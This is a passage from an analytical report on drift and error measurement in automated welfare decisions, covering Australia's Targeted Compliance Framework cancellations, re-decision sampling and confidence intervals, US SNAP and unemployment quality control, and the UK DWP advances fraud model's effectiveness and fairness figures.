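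On this account, the files already contain warnings before the accident, and a note that someone accepted them. The example agency could easily accept its own drift the same way, because each quarter's rise looks minor compared with the previous quarter.

The third account, Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011), puts more weight on the small size of each step and the role of regulators. One of Dekker's examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after the screw mechanism that moved part of its tail wore out. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline extended this interval in stages to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The regulator allowed the extensions, and the earlier ones had caused no obvious trouble. Before the crash, an observer would have found a series of approved extensions,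 each seeming to justify the next.

Dekker drew on Scott Snook's idea of *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Snook, a US Army officer, used the term in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which examines how American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Helicopter crews, for instance, routinely entered the patrolled zone before the fighters had swept it, which the fighter pilots did not expect. Such habits cause no trouble while each group works alone, but they become dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on each other and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. Before an accident, an observer would see several teams departing from the manual in apparently harmless ways.

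### Six routes to a smaller margin

A decision system can lose margin by at least six routes. Three of them act first on the error margin.

The margin can shrink because the population changes. Suppose 1% of the example agency's refusals of claimants with regular wages are wrongful, and 9% of its refusals of claimants whose earnings vary. If the second group accounts for an eighth of refusals, the overall rate is 2%, as it was at launch. If casual work spreads and that group's share rises to half, the overall rate reaches the 5% limit, although the software treats each claimant as before.

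The error rate can rise when the law changes before the software is updated. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 people each year, 2% of them wrongly, and a new law extends eligibility to 300 of the people it would have been right to refuse. Until someone updates the software, 5% of refusals will be wrong. The margin shrinks on the day the law takes effect, so a chart of earlier quarters gives no warning.

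A supplier can change the model without telling the agency, and Bajaj lists such updates as one cause of drift in systems built on language models. An update may raise or lower the error rate, and the usable margin is smaller until the agency tests again and finds out which. The usual accuracy score may not reveal the change. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of their outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. In an assistant that drafts questions to claimants, a similar change could mean that people with very different cases start getting the same few questions.

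Managers may also remove a safeguard by dropping a check to save staff time, as the UK tax authority HMRC did when it stopped checking people's employment before ending their child benefit, or by taking away officials' power to overrule the software, as Australia did in aged care. The loss may not show in the error rate until the software develops a fault, as when the example agency disbanded its review team.

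Reviewers can also come to defer to the software, which is harder to notice because the check stays in place. Suppose the example agency still has the reviewers who catch half of the software's wrongful refusals. If they come to trust the software and catch none, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. They still sign every case, and because they overrule the software less often, a manager could easily think the software has improved.

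Finally, patches can pile up. Each patch may introduce a fault, which would reduce the error margin, but the lasting damage is to the recovery margin, because staff gradually lose track of how the system reaches its decisions. When a claimant complains, staff first have to work out what the software did, and the claimant goes without money in the meantime.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

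A change in the law and a build-up of patches both affected Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. Job seekers collect demerit points for failures such as missed appointments, and those with enough points can enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third leads to cancellation, after which they get nothing for four weeks and must then reapply. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

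Until 8 April 2022, the Act said that a decision-maker who found no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officers also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. As a case where it might not be, the Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The software had no step for this decision, and officers did not make it. By 4 July 2024, the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

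An unlawful cancellation was not necessarily the wrong decision, because an officer who considered the person's circumstances might still have cancelled the payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is in charge of the framework, later reviewed all of the cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68% of those affected. The true share could be higher, because DEWR asked 361 people for more information when its records did not settle their cases, and only 54 supplied any.

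The mistake began during drafting. DEWR's policy staff saw the new wording as a better legal basis for existing practice and wanted no change in procedure. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the implications of the wording. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. The agencies met four days later, in April 2021, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns. As in Snook's account, each group relied on work that another had not done.

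The software also had faults unrelated to the amendment. The Ombudsman's first report lists five:

| Error | Origin | Found | Fixed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the penalty zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, including the next error |
| Same effect, by another cause | Policy changes in December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | Included above |
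| Kept people in the penalty zone after staff removed a demerit | Fixes for the first two errors | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| Put people in the penalty zone before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Cut two days from the time allowed to re-engage | Not stated | September 2024 | DEWR paused these cancellations | Unknown in November 2024 |

DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that two design flaws present since launch went undetected for over five years. But one of them appears to be the first error in the table, which DEWR's own IT staff found in April 2020. The department's assurance staff did not discover the resulting penalties until July 2023. Some people in the department therefore knew about the flaw for more than three years before it was fixed, which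 is close to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy.

Deloitte blamed the slow discovery largely on the lack of any reliable way to trace a decision back to the law. DEWR's documents listed over 370 business rules in the software but did not consistently link them to legislation or policy. They also did not separate the rules for judging job seekers' compliance from those that only kept the software working. Programmers had made some changes in a hurry, writing values directly into the code or using emergency fixes that departed from the original design. The department did not always follow its own policies on testing and change control. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled a particular person's case.

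Deloitte reissued its review in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and errors in its summary of a court case. Deloitte says the errors did not affect its findings, and the findings about the code and the business rules rest on departmental documents, interviews and technical analysis, not on the academic literature. Its total of at least 1,326 people affected matches the sum of the Ombudsman's figures, although both sets of figures come from DEWR.

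A more serious limitation is that the review covered neither Services Australia's systems nor human decision-making, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Deloitte reported receiving no records of officials exercising discretion, but the officers who handled these cases worked for Services Australia. The Ombudsman's finding is stronger evidence on this point because that investigation covered both agencies.

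### Why quality assurance missed the error

Both agencies had quality checks, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that none identified the unlawful cancellations. DEWR reviewed demerits, trained decision-makers and tested the software before each release. Its reviews mainly assessed whether individual decisions were appropriate. Its tests compared the software with the business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that they also compared it with the law.

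Services Australia's quality checks covered whether legislation supported each decision, and from October 2021 the agency also had a team to investigate serious harm to customers. But the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so these cancellations would have looked correct to both the quality checkers and the investigators. Adding reviewers who made the same assumption would not have helped, because they would have approved the same cancellations.

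External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. If cancellations came at a steady rate, more than a third of the 985 happened in that time. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped immediately after the first warning, but concluded that it should have acted quickly after the draft advice. While DEWR continued, job seekers bore the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

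The department did not announce the July pause. It briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024, mentioned the problem in a data release the next day and informed a Senate committee in February 2025. It first contacted the affected job seekers about compensation in June 2025. Someone who lost a payment in April 2022 could therefore have waited more than three years to hear about the error, long after the recovery margin was gone.

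### The agencies' replies and the second investigation

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report and acknowledged that its assurance work was fragmented across legal, policy and operational teams. Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had not planned any changes to procedure because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. That explains the mistake, but Parliament had enacted a discretion, and the agencies had to apply the law as written.

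The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, published in December 2025, found the compensation process unfair. The process required people to find information from years earlier to remedy the agencies' own error. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies had unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

The second investigation also found weaknesses earlier in the process, where private employment providers record job seekers' failures. Services Australia had rejected 27% of the 18,170 penalty-zone failures it investigated, but it was not clear how DEWR used that information. DEWR first told the investigators that it had an app for monitoring risky behaviour by providers, then said the app was unfinished. When DEWR had too little data to rate a provider on a measure, its rules called for a rating of "moderate", which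 officially meant that the provider was meeting expectations. This treats missing data as evidence of adequate performance, much like treating an empty incident record as proof of safety.

DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation to review automatic suspensions and ideally give people in the penalty zone five days to respond first, saying this was a policy matter for DEWR. It also thought the draft report gave too little attention to job seekers' earlier opportunities to explain their circumstances.

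A separate type of cancellation, for failing to re-engage with employment services within four weeks, may involve far more people. The Ombudsman cites an analysis in The Guardian that puts the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. DEWR replies in its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that a large majority of people who did not re-engage reported having a job three months later, so many of them may have lost nothing. This affects how much harm the cancellations did, but not whether they were lawful.

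The government has since set aside $44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). DEWR resumed the four-week cancellations and one type of suspension on 26 October 2026. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expects them to resume in early 2027 with more human involvement. The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to issue protections for people using digital employment services, but these are still in draft more than four years later.

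### Is drift only a story told in hindsight?

A sceptic could object that drift explains too much. Every large organisation has cost pressures, approved exceptions and procedures that staff do not follow exactly. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the ones that led to it and call the result drift. Organisations that never have an accident have the same conditions but are rarely written about. Vaughan, Dekker and Snook all worked backwards from disasters, so their cases cannot show how often the same signs lead to nothing.

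The Australian case partly supports the sceptic, because much of it was not a slow decline. Deloitte traced most of the framework's problems to its original design in 2018, and the unlawful cancellations became possible on a single day. Only the build-up of fixes, and the loss of understanding that came with it, closely resembles drift as Rasmussen or Dekker described it.

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argued that organisations under competitive pressure never stop adapting, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. Naming the limit and the measurement before anything goes wrong also makes a claim of drift testable. Suppose someone at the example agency predicts that the wrongful share will rise from 2% by half a percentage point each quarter. A share of 3.5% after three quarters would support the prediction, and a share still at 2% would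 count against it.

DEWR could have set up such a test in April 2022 by counting how often officers found that someone had no reasonable excuse but left the payment in place, as the new law allowed. Cancellations averaged about 37 a month. If officers had been using the discretion to spare even one person in ten, the chance of sparing nobody in 37 cases would have been 0.9^37, or about 2%. A count of zero by early May 2022 would have been a good reason to examine the software, sixteen months before the lawyers raised the problem. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from failures like this one, which go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement.

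The reply works well for detecting a loss of margin if someone chooses the right measurement. In April 2022 DEWR's policy staff believed that nothing needed to change, so they had no reason to count spared payments. Someone who did not share that belief would have had to read the new Act and propose the count. A limit can also move after someone has set it, as NASA's standard for O-ring damage did, which is another reason not to let the team that runs the system control it.

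The reply gives much less support to the theories themselves. A measured rise in errors would show that a system had become worse, but not that cost pressure or normalization was the cause. To test that, researchers would have to follow many organisations, including ones where nothing goes wrong, and record the warning signs before they knew the outcomes. An agency has reason to act without waiting for such a study if its wrongful share has passed 4% and is still rising towards a limit of 5%, whether or not Rasmussen, Vaughan or Dekker has the right explanation.

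## Measuring error rates when most errors go undiscovered

An agency can act on a wrongful share above 4% only if it has measured that share, and it cannot measure it from its own files. It learns the correct answer for a case, called the *label*, mainly when someone reopens the case because the claimant appealed or an investigator became suspicious. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. Banks have it too, because a bank learns whether someone would have repaid a loan only if it lends the money.

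Suppose the example agency refuses 10,000 people each year and 1,200 of them appeal. As before, one in five of the 200 wrongly refused people realise the mistake, and all 40 of them appeal. Suppose also that the appeals body always decides correctly.

| Refusals in a year | Number | Wrongful | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 1,200 | 40 | 3.3% |
| Not appealed | 8,800 | 160 | 1.8% |
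| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The agency can fill in only the first row. A manager who assumes that every uncontested refusal was correct will estimate the error rate at 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure. A manager who assumes that appealed refusals are typical of all refusals will estimate it at 3.3%. If the true rate rose to the 5% limit and people's habits stayed the same, the first manager would report 1% and the second 8.2%.

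No standard correction fixes the bias in error rates estimated from appeals, because its direction depends on who appeals. Appeals overstate the error rate here because wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal than other refused people. If they were less likely to appeal, perhaps because most errors affected people who could not understand the decision letter, appeals would understate the rate.

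### Drawing and re-deciding a sample

The remedy is a *re-decision sample*, a random sample of cases that trained reviewers decide again without seeing the first result. Every decision needs a known chance of selection, including refusals that nobody contested and approvals that the software never flagged. Someone outside the team that runs the system should draw the sample. The reviewers must finish every case in it, because the hardest files to complete may also contain the most mistakes.

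A simple random sample of 400 decisions would contain only about 40 refusals, and at launch, on average, fewer than one of those would be wrongful. The agency should therefore sample refusals and approvals separately. It may also want to oversample groups where it expects more errors, but then it has to weight the results. At launch, an eighth of the example agency's refusals go to claimants with varying earnings, and 9% of those are wrongful, compared with 1% of the rest. If reviewers take 200 refusals from each group, they should find about 18 wrongful ones in the first and 2 in the second. That is 20 out of 400, or 5%, and an analyst who forgot to weight the results would report that the agency had reached its limit. Weighting each group by its share of refusals gives the correct figure of 2%.

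Reviewers should get the application and the evidence, but not the decision, the software's score or the letter, because people who know the first answer tend to move towards it. Deleting the decision field isn't enough to hide that answer, since case notes often reveal it. Reviewers who receive only refusals also know the first answer to every case, and mixing in approvals solves this.

The re-decision also has to be more thorough than an ordinary check, because a quick review can miss errors and so produce a low error rate. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relaxed some controls during the pandemic and reviewed the claims afterwards. Neil Couling, the director general who ran the response, was puzzled that the reviews found so little fraud. According to his evidence in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), the department's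 analysts told him that the sampling behind their official statistics was much more detailed than the reviews.

Two reviewers should decide at least some of the cases independently, and the agency should measure how often they disagree. Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each marked 2% of refusals as wrongful at random would still agree on 96% of cases. A more useful measure is how often both reviewers called a refusal wrongful when at least one did. A senior reviewer can settle most disagreements. Where the law leaves room for judgment, the agency can report a range. If reviewers agree that 8 of 400 refusals were wrongful and cannot settle another 6, the estimate is 2% without the disputed cases and 3.5% with them.

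Small reviewer errors matter a great deal at these rates. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of wrongful refusals, and mistakenly call a share *f* of correct refusals wrongful, the share they report will be

*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the true error rate. Suppose they catch 90% of wrongful refusals and raise a false alarm on 2% of correct ones. At a true rate of 2%, they will report about 3.8%, and more than half of the "errors" will be their own. An agency that knows *s* and *f* can work backwards, because *e* is the reported share minus *f*, divided by *s* − *f*. To learn *s* and *f*, it has to test reviewers on cases with known answers.

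### What 400 refusals can show

Suppose careful reviewers re-decide 400 randomly chosen refusals and make no mistakes. On average, they will find 8 wrongful refusals if the true error rate *e* is 2%, and 20 if it is 5%. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of 400*e*(1 − *e*), which is 2.8 at 2% and 4.4 at 5%. In about 19 samples out of 20, the count will fall between 3 and 14 at a 2% rate and between 12 and 29 at a 5% rate, so a count of 13 would be unsurprising at either rate.

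The agency sees one count and has to reason back to the rate. These are the exact 95% intervals:

| Wrongful refusals found in 400 | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Wrongful refusals a year at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.9–3.9% | 90–390 |
| 12 | 3.0% | 1.6–5.2% | 160–520 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 3.1–7.6% | 310–760 |

A count of 8 is good evidence that the agency is within its limit, which a year without recorded incidents was not. The estimated margin is 3 percentage points, but the agency can rely on only 1.1 points, the distance from the interval's upper end at 3.9% to the limit at 5%. With 12 wrongful refusals, the estimate is still well below the limit, but the interval crosses it. A count of 20 can't show whether the agency is just inside the limit or far beyond it, but it is reason enough to act without waiting to find out.

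Eleven wrongful refusals is the highest count at which the interval still excludes 5%. At launch, the agency has about an 89% chance of finding 11 or fewer, so even with a sound system, the sample will fail to rule out 5% about one time in nine. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. With 1,600 re-decisions and 32 wrongful refusals, the interval would run from 1.4% to 2.8%. Tracking the rate from quarter to quarter requires different tests, which the next section covers.

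### Quality control in US food aid

SNAP has run re-decision samples in every state for decades. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State reviewers review each case again, normally interviewing the household and checking its income. Federal reviewers then repeat some of the state's reviews, and USDA uses the differences to adjust the state's result.

The resulting payment error rate is a share of benefit dollars, not households. It adds overpayments and underpayments together and excludes errors below a threshold, which was $57 a month in fiscal 2025. The national rate was 10.93% in fiscal 2024 and 10.62% in fiscal 2025.

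The 17% figure for inaccurate decisions in fiscal 2023 comes from the separate sample of denials, terminations and suspensions. State reviewers judge these cases mainly from the file, so they are less likely to notice that a caseworker never asked for a fact that would have changed the result. An agency that wants to count wrongful refusals should contact the people affected.

Until now, the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, a state will pay 5% of its benefit costs if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. For the first year, states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, so reviewers are already working on cases that will determine what states pay. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits would pay nothing at 5.9% and $50 million at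 6.1%. Many states' rates are estimated from roughly a thousand cases, so chance alone could account for that difference.

States with very high error rates in 2025, about 13.3% or more, can start paying a year later than the others, so a state slightly below that level would have saved money in the short run by making more mistakes.

States have biased their samples before, when much less money was at stake. In 2015 USDA's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and special committees to lower their reported error rates rather than make fewer errors. USDA found the data so unreliable that it published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The Justice Department alleged that several states had biased their reviews on a consultant's advice and collected performance bonuses for the resulting low error rates. In 2017 Virginia agreed to pay about $7.1 million and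 Wisconsin almost $7 million to settle.

Giving an extra review only to cases with errors biases a sample, even if each review looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the example agency is at its limit, its sample contains 20 wrongful refusals, and a committee re-examines only those and decides that eight were correct after all. The reported rate drops from 5% to 3%. A fair review would also cover some of the 380 refusals that reviewers had approved, where any change could only raise the error count. Federal re-review is supposed to catch this bias, but it failed to for years, partly because federal reviewers often worked from files that the states had prepared.

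### Denied unemployment claims

The US Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme covers unemployment insurance similarly. State investigators re-examine random samples of paid claims and, since 2001, of denials. They sample denials in three groups, based on whether the state found that the worker had earned too little, lost the job for a disqualifying reason, or failed a continuing condition such as looking for work. Because the investigators contact claimants, employers and others who might know the facts, this design is better for finding wrongful denials than a review based mainly on the file.

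Splitting the denials by reason also helps the state find the source of errors. A high error rate among denials for low earnings suggests a problem with wage records, while one among denials over lost jobs suggests a problem with how adjudicators weigh conflicting accounts. The drawback is that each group's sample is small, normally 150 denials a year. If the example agency re-decided only 150 refusals and found 3 wrongful ones, its interval would run from 0.4% to 5.7%, and it could not rule out having exceeded its limit. Samples of this size can reveal that a state wrongly denies a fifth of claims, but not that the rate has risen from 2% to 4%.

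Neither programme includes people who gave up before the state made a decision. Someone who abandons a confusing online form receives no decision, so they don't appear in any sample of decisions.

### The UK model that flags benefit advances

DWP's main measurement is also a random sample, normally of about 20,000 cases. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) states that the benefits DWP sampled for 2025–26 made up 91% of its benefit spending. Overpayments on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5%. The rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 percentage points, largely because Universal Credit, which has a high error rate, had become a bigger share of the total. These rates cover only errors in payments, so they leave out people whom DWP wrongly refuses altogether, because those people have no payment to sample.

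New claimants can ask DWP for a repayable advance to live on until their first regular payment. Since 2021 DWP has also used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk before paying them. An employee approves or declines the requests that the model scores as high risk. The model scored about a million people in one year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

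DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) describes a partial solution to the problem of selective labels. DWP sends employees a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk, mixed in with the high-risk ones, so it learns something about requests it would otherwise have paid without a check. The employees do not see the score and are not told that the model referred the case, so they cannot simply defer to the model.

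The choice of which requests to check affects the model's training as well as its evaluation. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's heavily redacted entry in the government's register of algorithms. If employees checked only the requests that the model flagged, each new version would learn mostly about the kinds of people the last version flagged.

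However, this design can't give DWP a rate of wrongful decisions, because it measures how often employees agree with the model's suspicion. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then declines to pay, and nobody in the published evaluation decides those cases again. If an employee wrongly turns down a genuine claimant, the evaluation counts that as a fraud the model found. For flagged requests that employees approve, the median time from request to payment is one day, which is good for claimants but suggests a quick check rather than a full investigation.

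DWP also doesn't know how common fraud in advances is. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, its permanent secretary, Peter Schofield (2025), told MPs that it had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure this. It infers from its wider statistics that the loss in 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million, on advances totalling £0.8 billion. The lack of a direct estimate is odd, because a random sample of low-risk requests and another of high-risk ones, properly weighted, would provide one. Perhaps DWP doesn't trust such an estimate because the samples are too small or the employees' checks aren't thorough enough.

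### What "3 times more effective" leaves out

DWP's headline claim is that the model is "around 3 times more effective" at finding fraud risk than a random control group. The exact figure, 2.9, is the share of high-risk requests that employees judged fraudulent divided by the share in the control group, which combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

If that means half of each, simply pooled, the figure is impossible. Call the share of fraud *h* among high-risk requests and *l* among low-risk ones. The control group's share would be (*h* + *l*)/2, and the ratio would be

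*h* ÷ ((*h* + *l*)/2) = 2*h*/(*h* + *l*)

This can't exceed 2, even if every low-risk request is genuine. DWP must therefore have weighted the two halves, or sampled the same proportion of each group so that the control group resembled all requests. Either is sensible, but the published method does not specify which one DWP used. As with the example agency's false 5%, the result depends on the weights.

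A ratio also hides both of the rates behind it. A model that is right about 2.9% of the people it flags, when 1% of all requests are fraudulent, is 2.9 times better than chance. So is one that is right about 87% of them when the base rate is 30%. Schofield wrote that employees had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. These two calculations both fit that number and the ratio of 2.9, assuming that every rejection was correct:

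| If this share of requests is fraudulent | Share of flags that are right | Flags a year | Genuine claimants flagged a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 22% | About 10,700 | About 8,400 |
| 1% | 2.9% | About 80,000 | About 78,000 |

The 7.5% is the top of DWP's range by value (£60 million out of £0.8 billion), applied here to the number of requests. The real figure could lie outside both rows. DWP could resolve this by publishing how many requests the model flagged and how many of the flagged requests employees declined.

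The savings are small whichever row is closer to the truth. Schofield put them at less than £5 million over the three years, which is at most about £700 for each rejected request. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP would not say whether the savings exceed its spending on the model. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Schofield defended the model as a small experiment among many controls, and said the others have prevented far more fraud. That is a fair defence of DWP's overall approach, but it weakens the case for this model.

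### Who gets flagged, and how often the flag is right

DWP compared how likely each group was to be flagged and how likely an employee was to decline a request after a flag. A value of 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
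| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the older group were correct much less often. DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. DWP still saw "minimal concerns" about discrimination or harm to genuine claimants, mainly because a person makes every decision and the median delay is a day. The figure for people aged 66 and over is extreme, but they made up only 0.1% of the requests.

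Couling told MPs that the model flags pensioners because they cannot normally get Universal Credit, although they can if their partner is younger. When Sarah Olney, an MP on the committee, pointed out that the problem began at age 45, he replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. Mixed-age couples may explain some of the flags, but probably not most of the excess, because the model flagged couples less often than single people overall.

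DWP's standard for a good result is too weak. DWP treats the two measures as consistent if they point the same way, so it counted the result for couples as a success because both ratios are below 1. But the model flagged couples 83% as often as single people, and a flag on a couple was only 24% as likely to lead to a rejection. Together, these figures mean that couples had about a fifth as many rejections per request while facing nearly as many checks. On the face of it, the model flags couples far too often. Hit rates can differ between groups for innocent reasons, since one group may have more requests just above the cut-off and fewer far above it, but a fourfold difference needs explaining.

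The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about as likely to lead to a rejection. The similar rejection rates could mean that the model was tracking real differences in fraud, or that it over-flagged foreigners and employees were too quick to doubt foreign documents. Only deciding the rejected requests again could show which explanation is right. In either case, genuine non-UK claimants had to go through more than twice as many checks.

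In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. It had seen classified evidence that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Leaving nationality out does not prevent a disparity, because other details of a claim can correlate with it. The published ratio of 2.27 arose whether or not the model used nationality. However, that ratio covers all non-UK nationals, while the authority was concerned with people from the EU and a few neighbouring countries.

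Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act that DWP could test. Claimants may skip the questions about the others, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people give them. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model did. DWP also has data on nationality, illness and living as a couple, but these are not protected characteristics under the Act, and DWP warns against using them as substitutes. Nobody outside DWP can therefore tell whether the model treats people differently by race, sex, disability or religion, and apparently DWP can't either. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". The 70% threshold reasonably guards against misleading results, but the department could follow up a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants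 who skipped the questions.

Couling objects more fundamentally to the fairness assessment, which he has renamed an "effectiveness" assessment. He told MPs that fraudsters lie about themselves, for instance by claiming to be disabled because it pays more, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. He is right that flag rates alone prove little. But this model flagged people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others, so his example does not explain its disparities. Nor does it show how many genuine claimants the model flags.

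### After the retraining

The new effectiveness assessment went to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026, and the committee published it in September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A smaller gap in flag rates would be weak evidence that retraining had worked, because DWP could narrow the gap by flagging more young people. A higher hit rate for people over 45 and for couples, reported with the number of flags in each group, would be better evidence.

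In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That reply depends on what counts as an "investigation", because the advances model sends requests to employees who check them for fraud, and DWP counts the outcomes of those checks.

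By November DWP was testing another model on live claims, to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews are done on a much larger scale than the checks on advances. Schofield told MPs in December 2025 that DWP had reviewed 900,000 cases the previous year, with about 6,000 people working on them.

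Couling said at the same hearing that the reviews were finding something wrong in about 28% of cases. He gave 24% as the figure for all errors in the system, including errors of a penny. The two figures are not directly comparable because the reviews aim for larger errors. A hit rate means little without a random baseline that uses the same definition of an error. If DWP judges the new model only on the claims the model selects, it will not know what the model missed. Choosing the claims for 1% of the reviews at random would provide 9,000 cases, enough to measure an error rate of about 24% to within one percentage point. To find out how often the reviews themselves wrongly cut someone's payment, DWP would also have to re-decide a sample of the reviewed claims.

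## Statistical tests for change when correct answers are scarce

A re-decision sample estimates the share of refusals that were wrongful in one period. To detect drift, the agency has to compare periods and judge whether a change is real. Even if the true share stays at 2%, about one in twenty samples of 100 refusals will contain 5 or more wrongful ones by chance. Re-decisions also take skilled staff, so researchers have looked for tests that need few labels or none.

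### Changes in who applies and changes in the right answer

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual classification of changes in data. A *covariate shift* is a change in the cases that arrive, while the right answer for each case stays the same. The example agency would see one if more people with varying earnings applied. *Concept drift* is a change in the right answer for the same case, as when a new law makes some previously ineligible people eligible. *Label shift* is a change in how common each right answer is, while cases with the same right answer look as they did before. It happens every winter when flu becomes more common among patients, and a recession could cause it in benefit claims by making more applicants eligible.

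None of these terms indicates whether a change is harmful. A covariate shift, for example, can raise or lower the share of the example agency's refusals that are wrongful. If claimants with varying earnings go from an eighth of refusals to half, that share rises from 2% to 5%, as shown in the section on shrinking margins. If they go from an eighth to a sixteenth, it falls to 1.5%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether errors have risen by more than a set tolerance, whatever type of shift caused the rise.

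### Why some changes are invisible without labels

In the earlier example, a new law raises the agency's wrongful share from 2% to 5% because nobody has updated the software. If the same kinds of people apply as before, the software decides their claims as before, so a test that looks only at the applications and decisions receives the same kind of data as it did under the old law. Any such test, however sophisticated, will therefore give alarms no more often than it would if nothing had changed. If its false-alarm rate is 5% of quarters, it will still give an alarm in 5% of quarters under the new law. Adding the software's confidence in each decision doesn't help, because the software calculates that from the application too.

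Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a formal version of this for models that rank company shares, and checks it on pictures. A monitor's score is the chance that it gives a bad batch a higher warning level than a good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.955 when the pictures were corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the correct answers changed.

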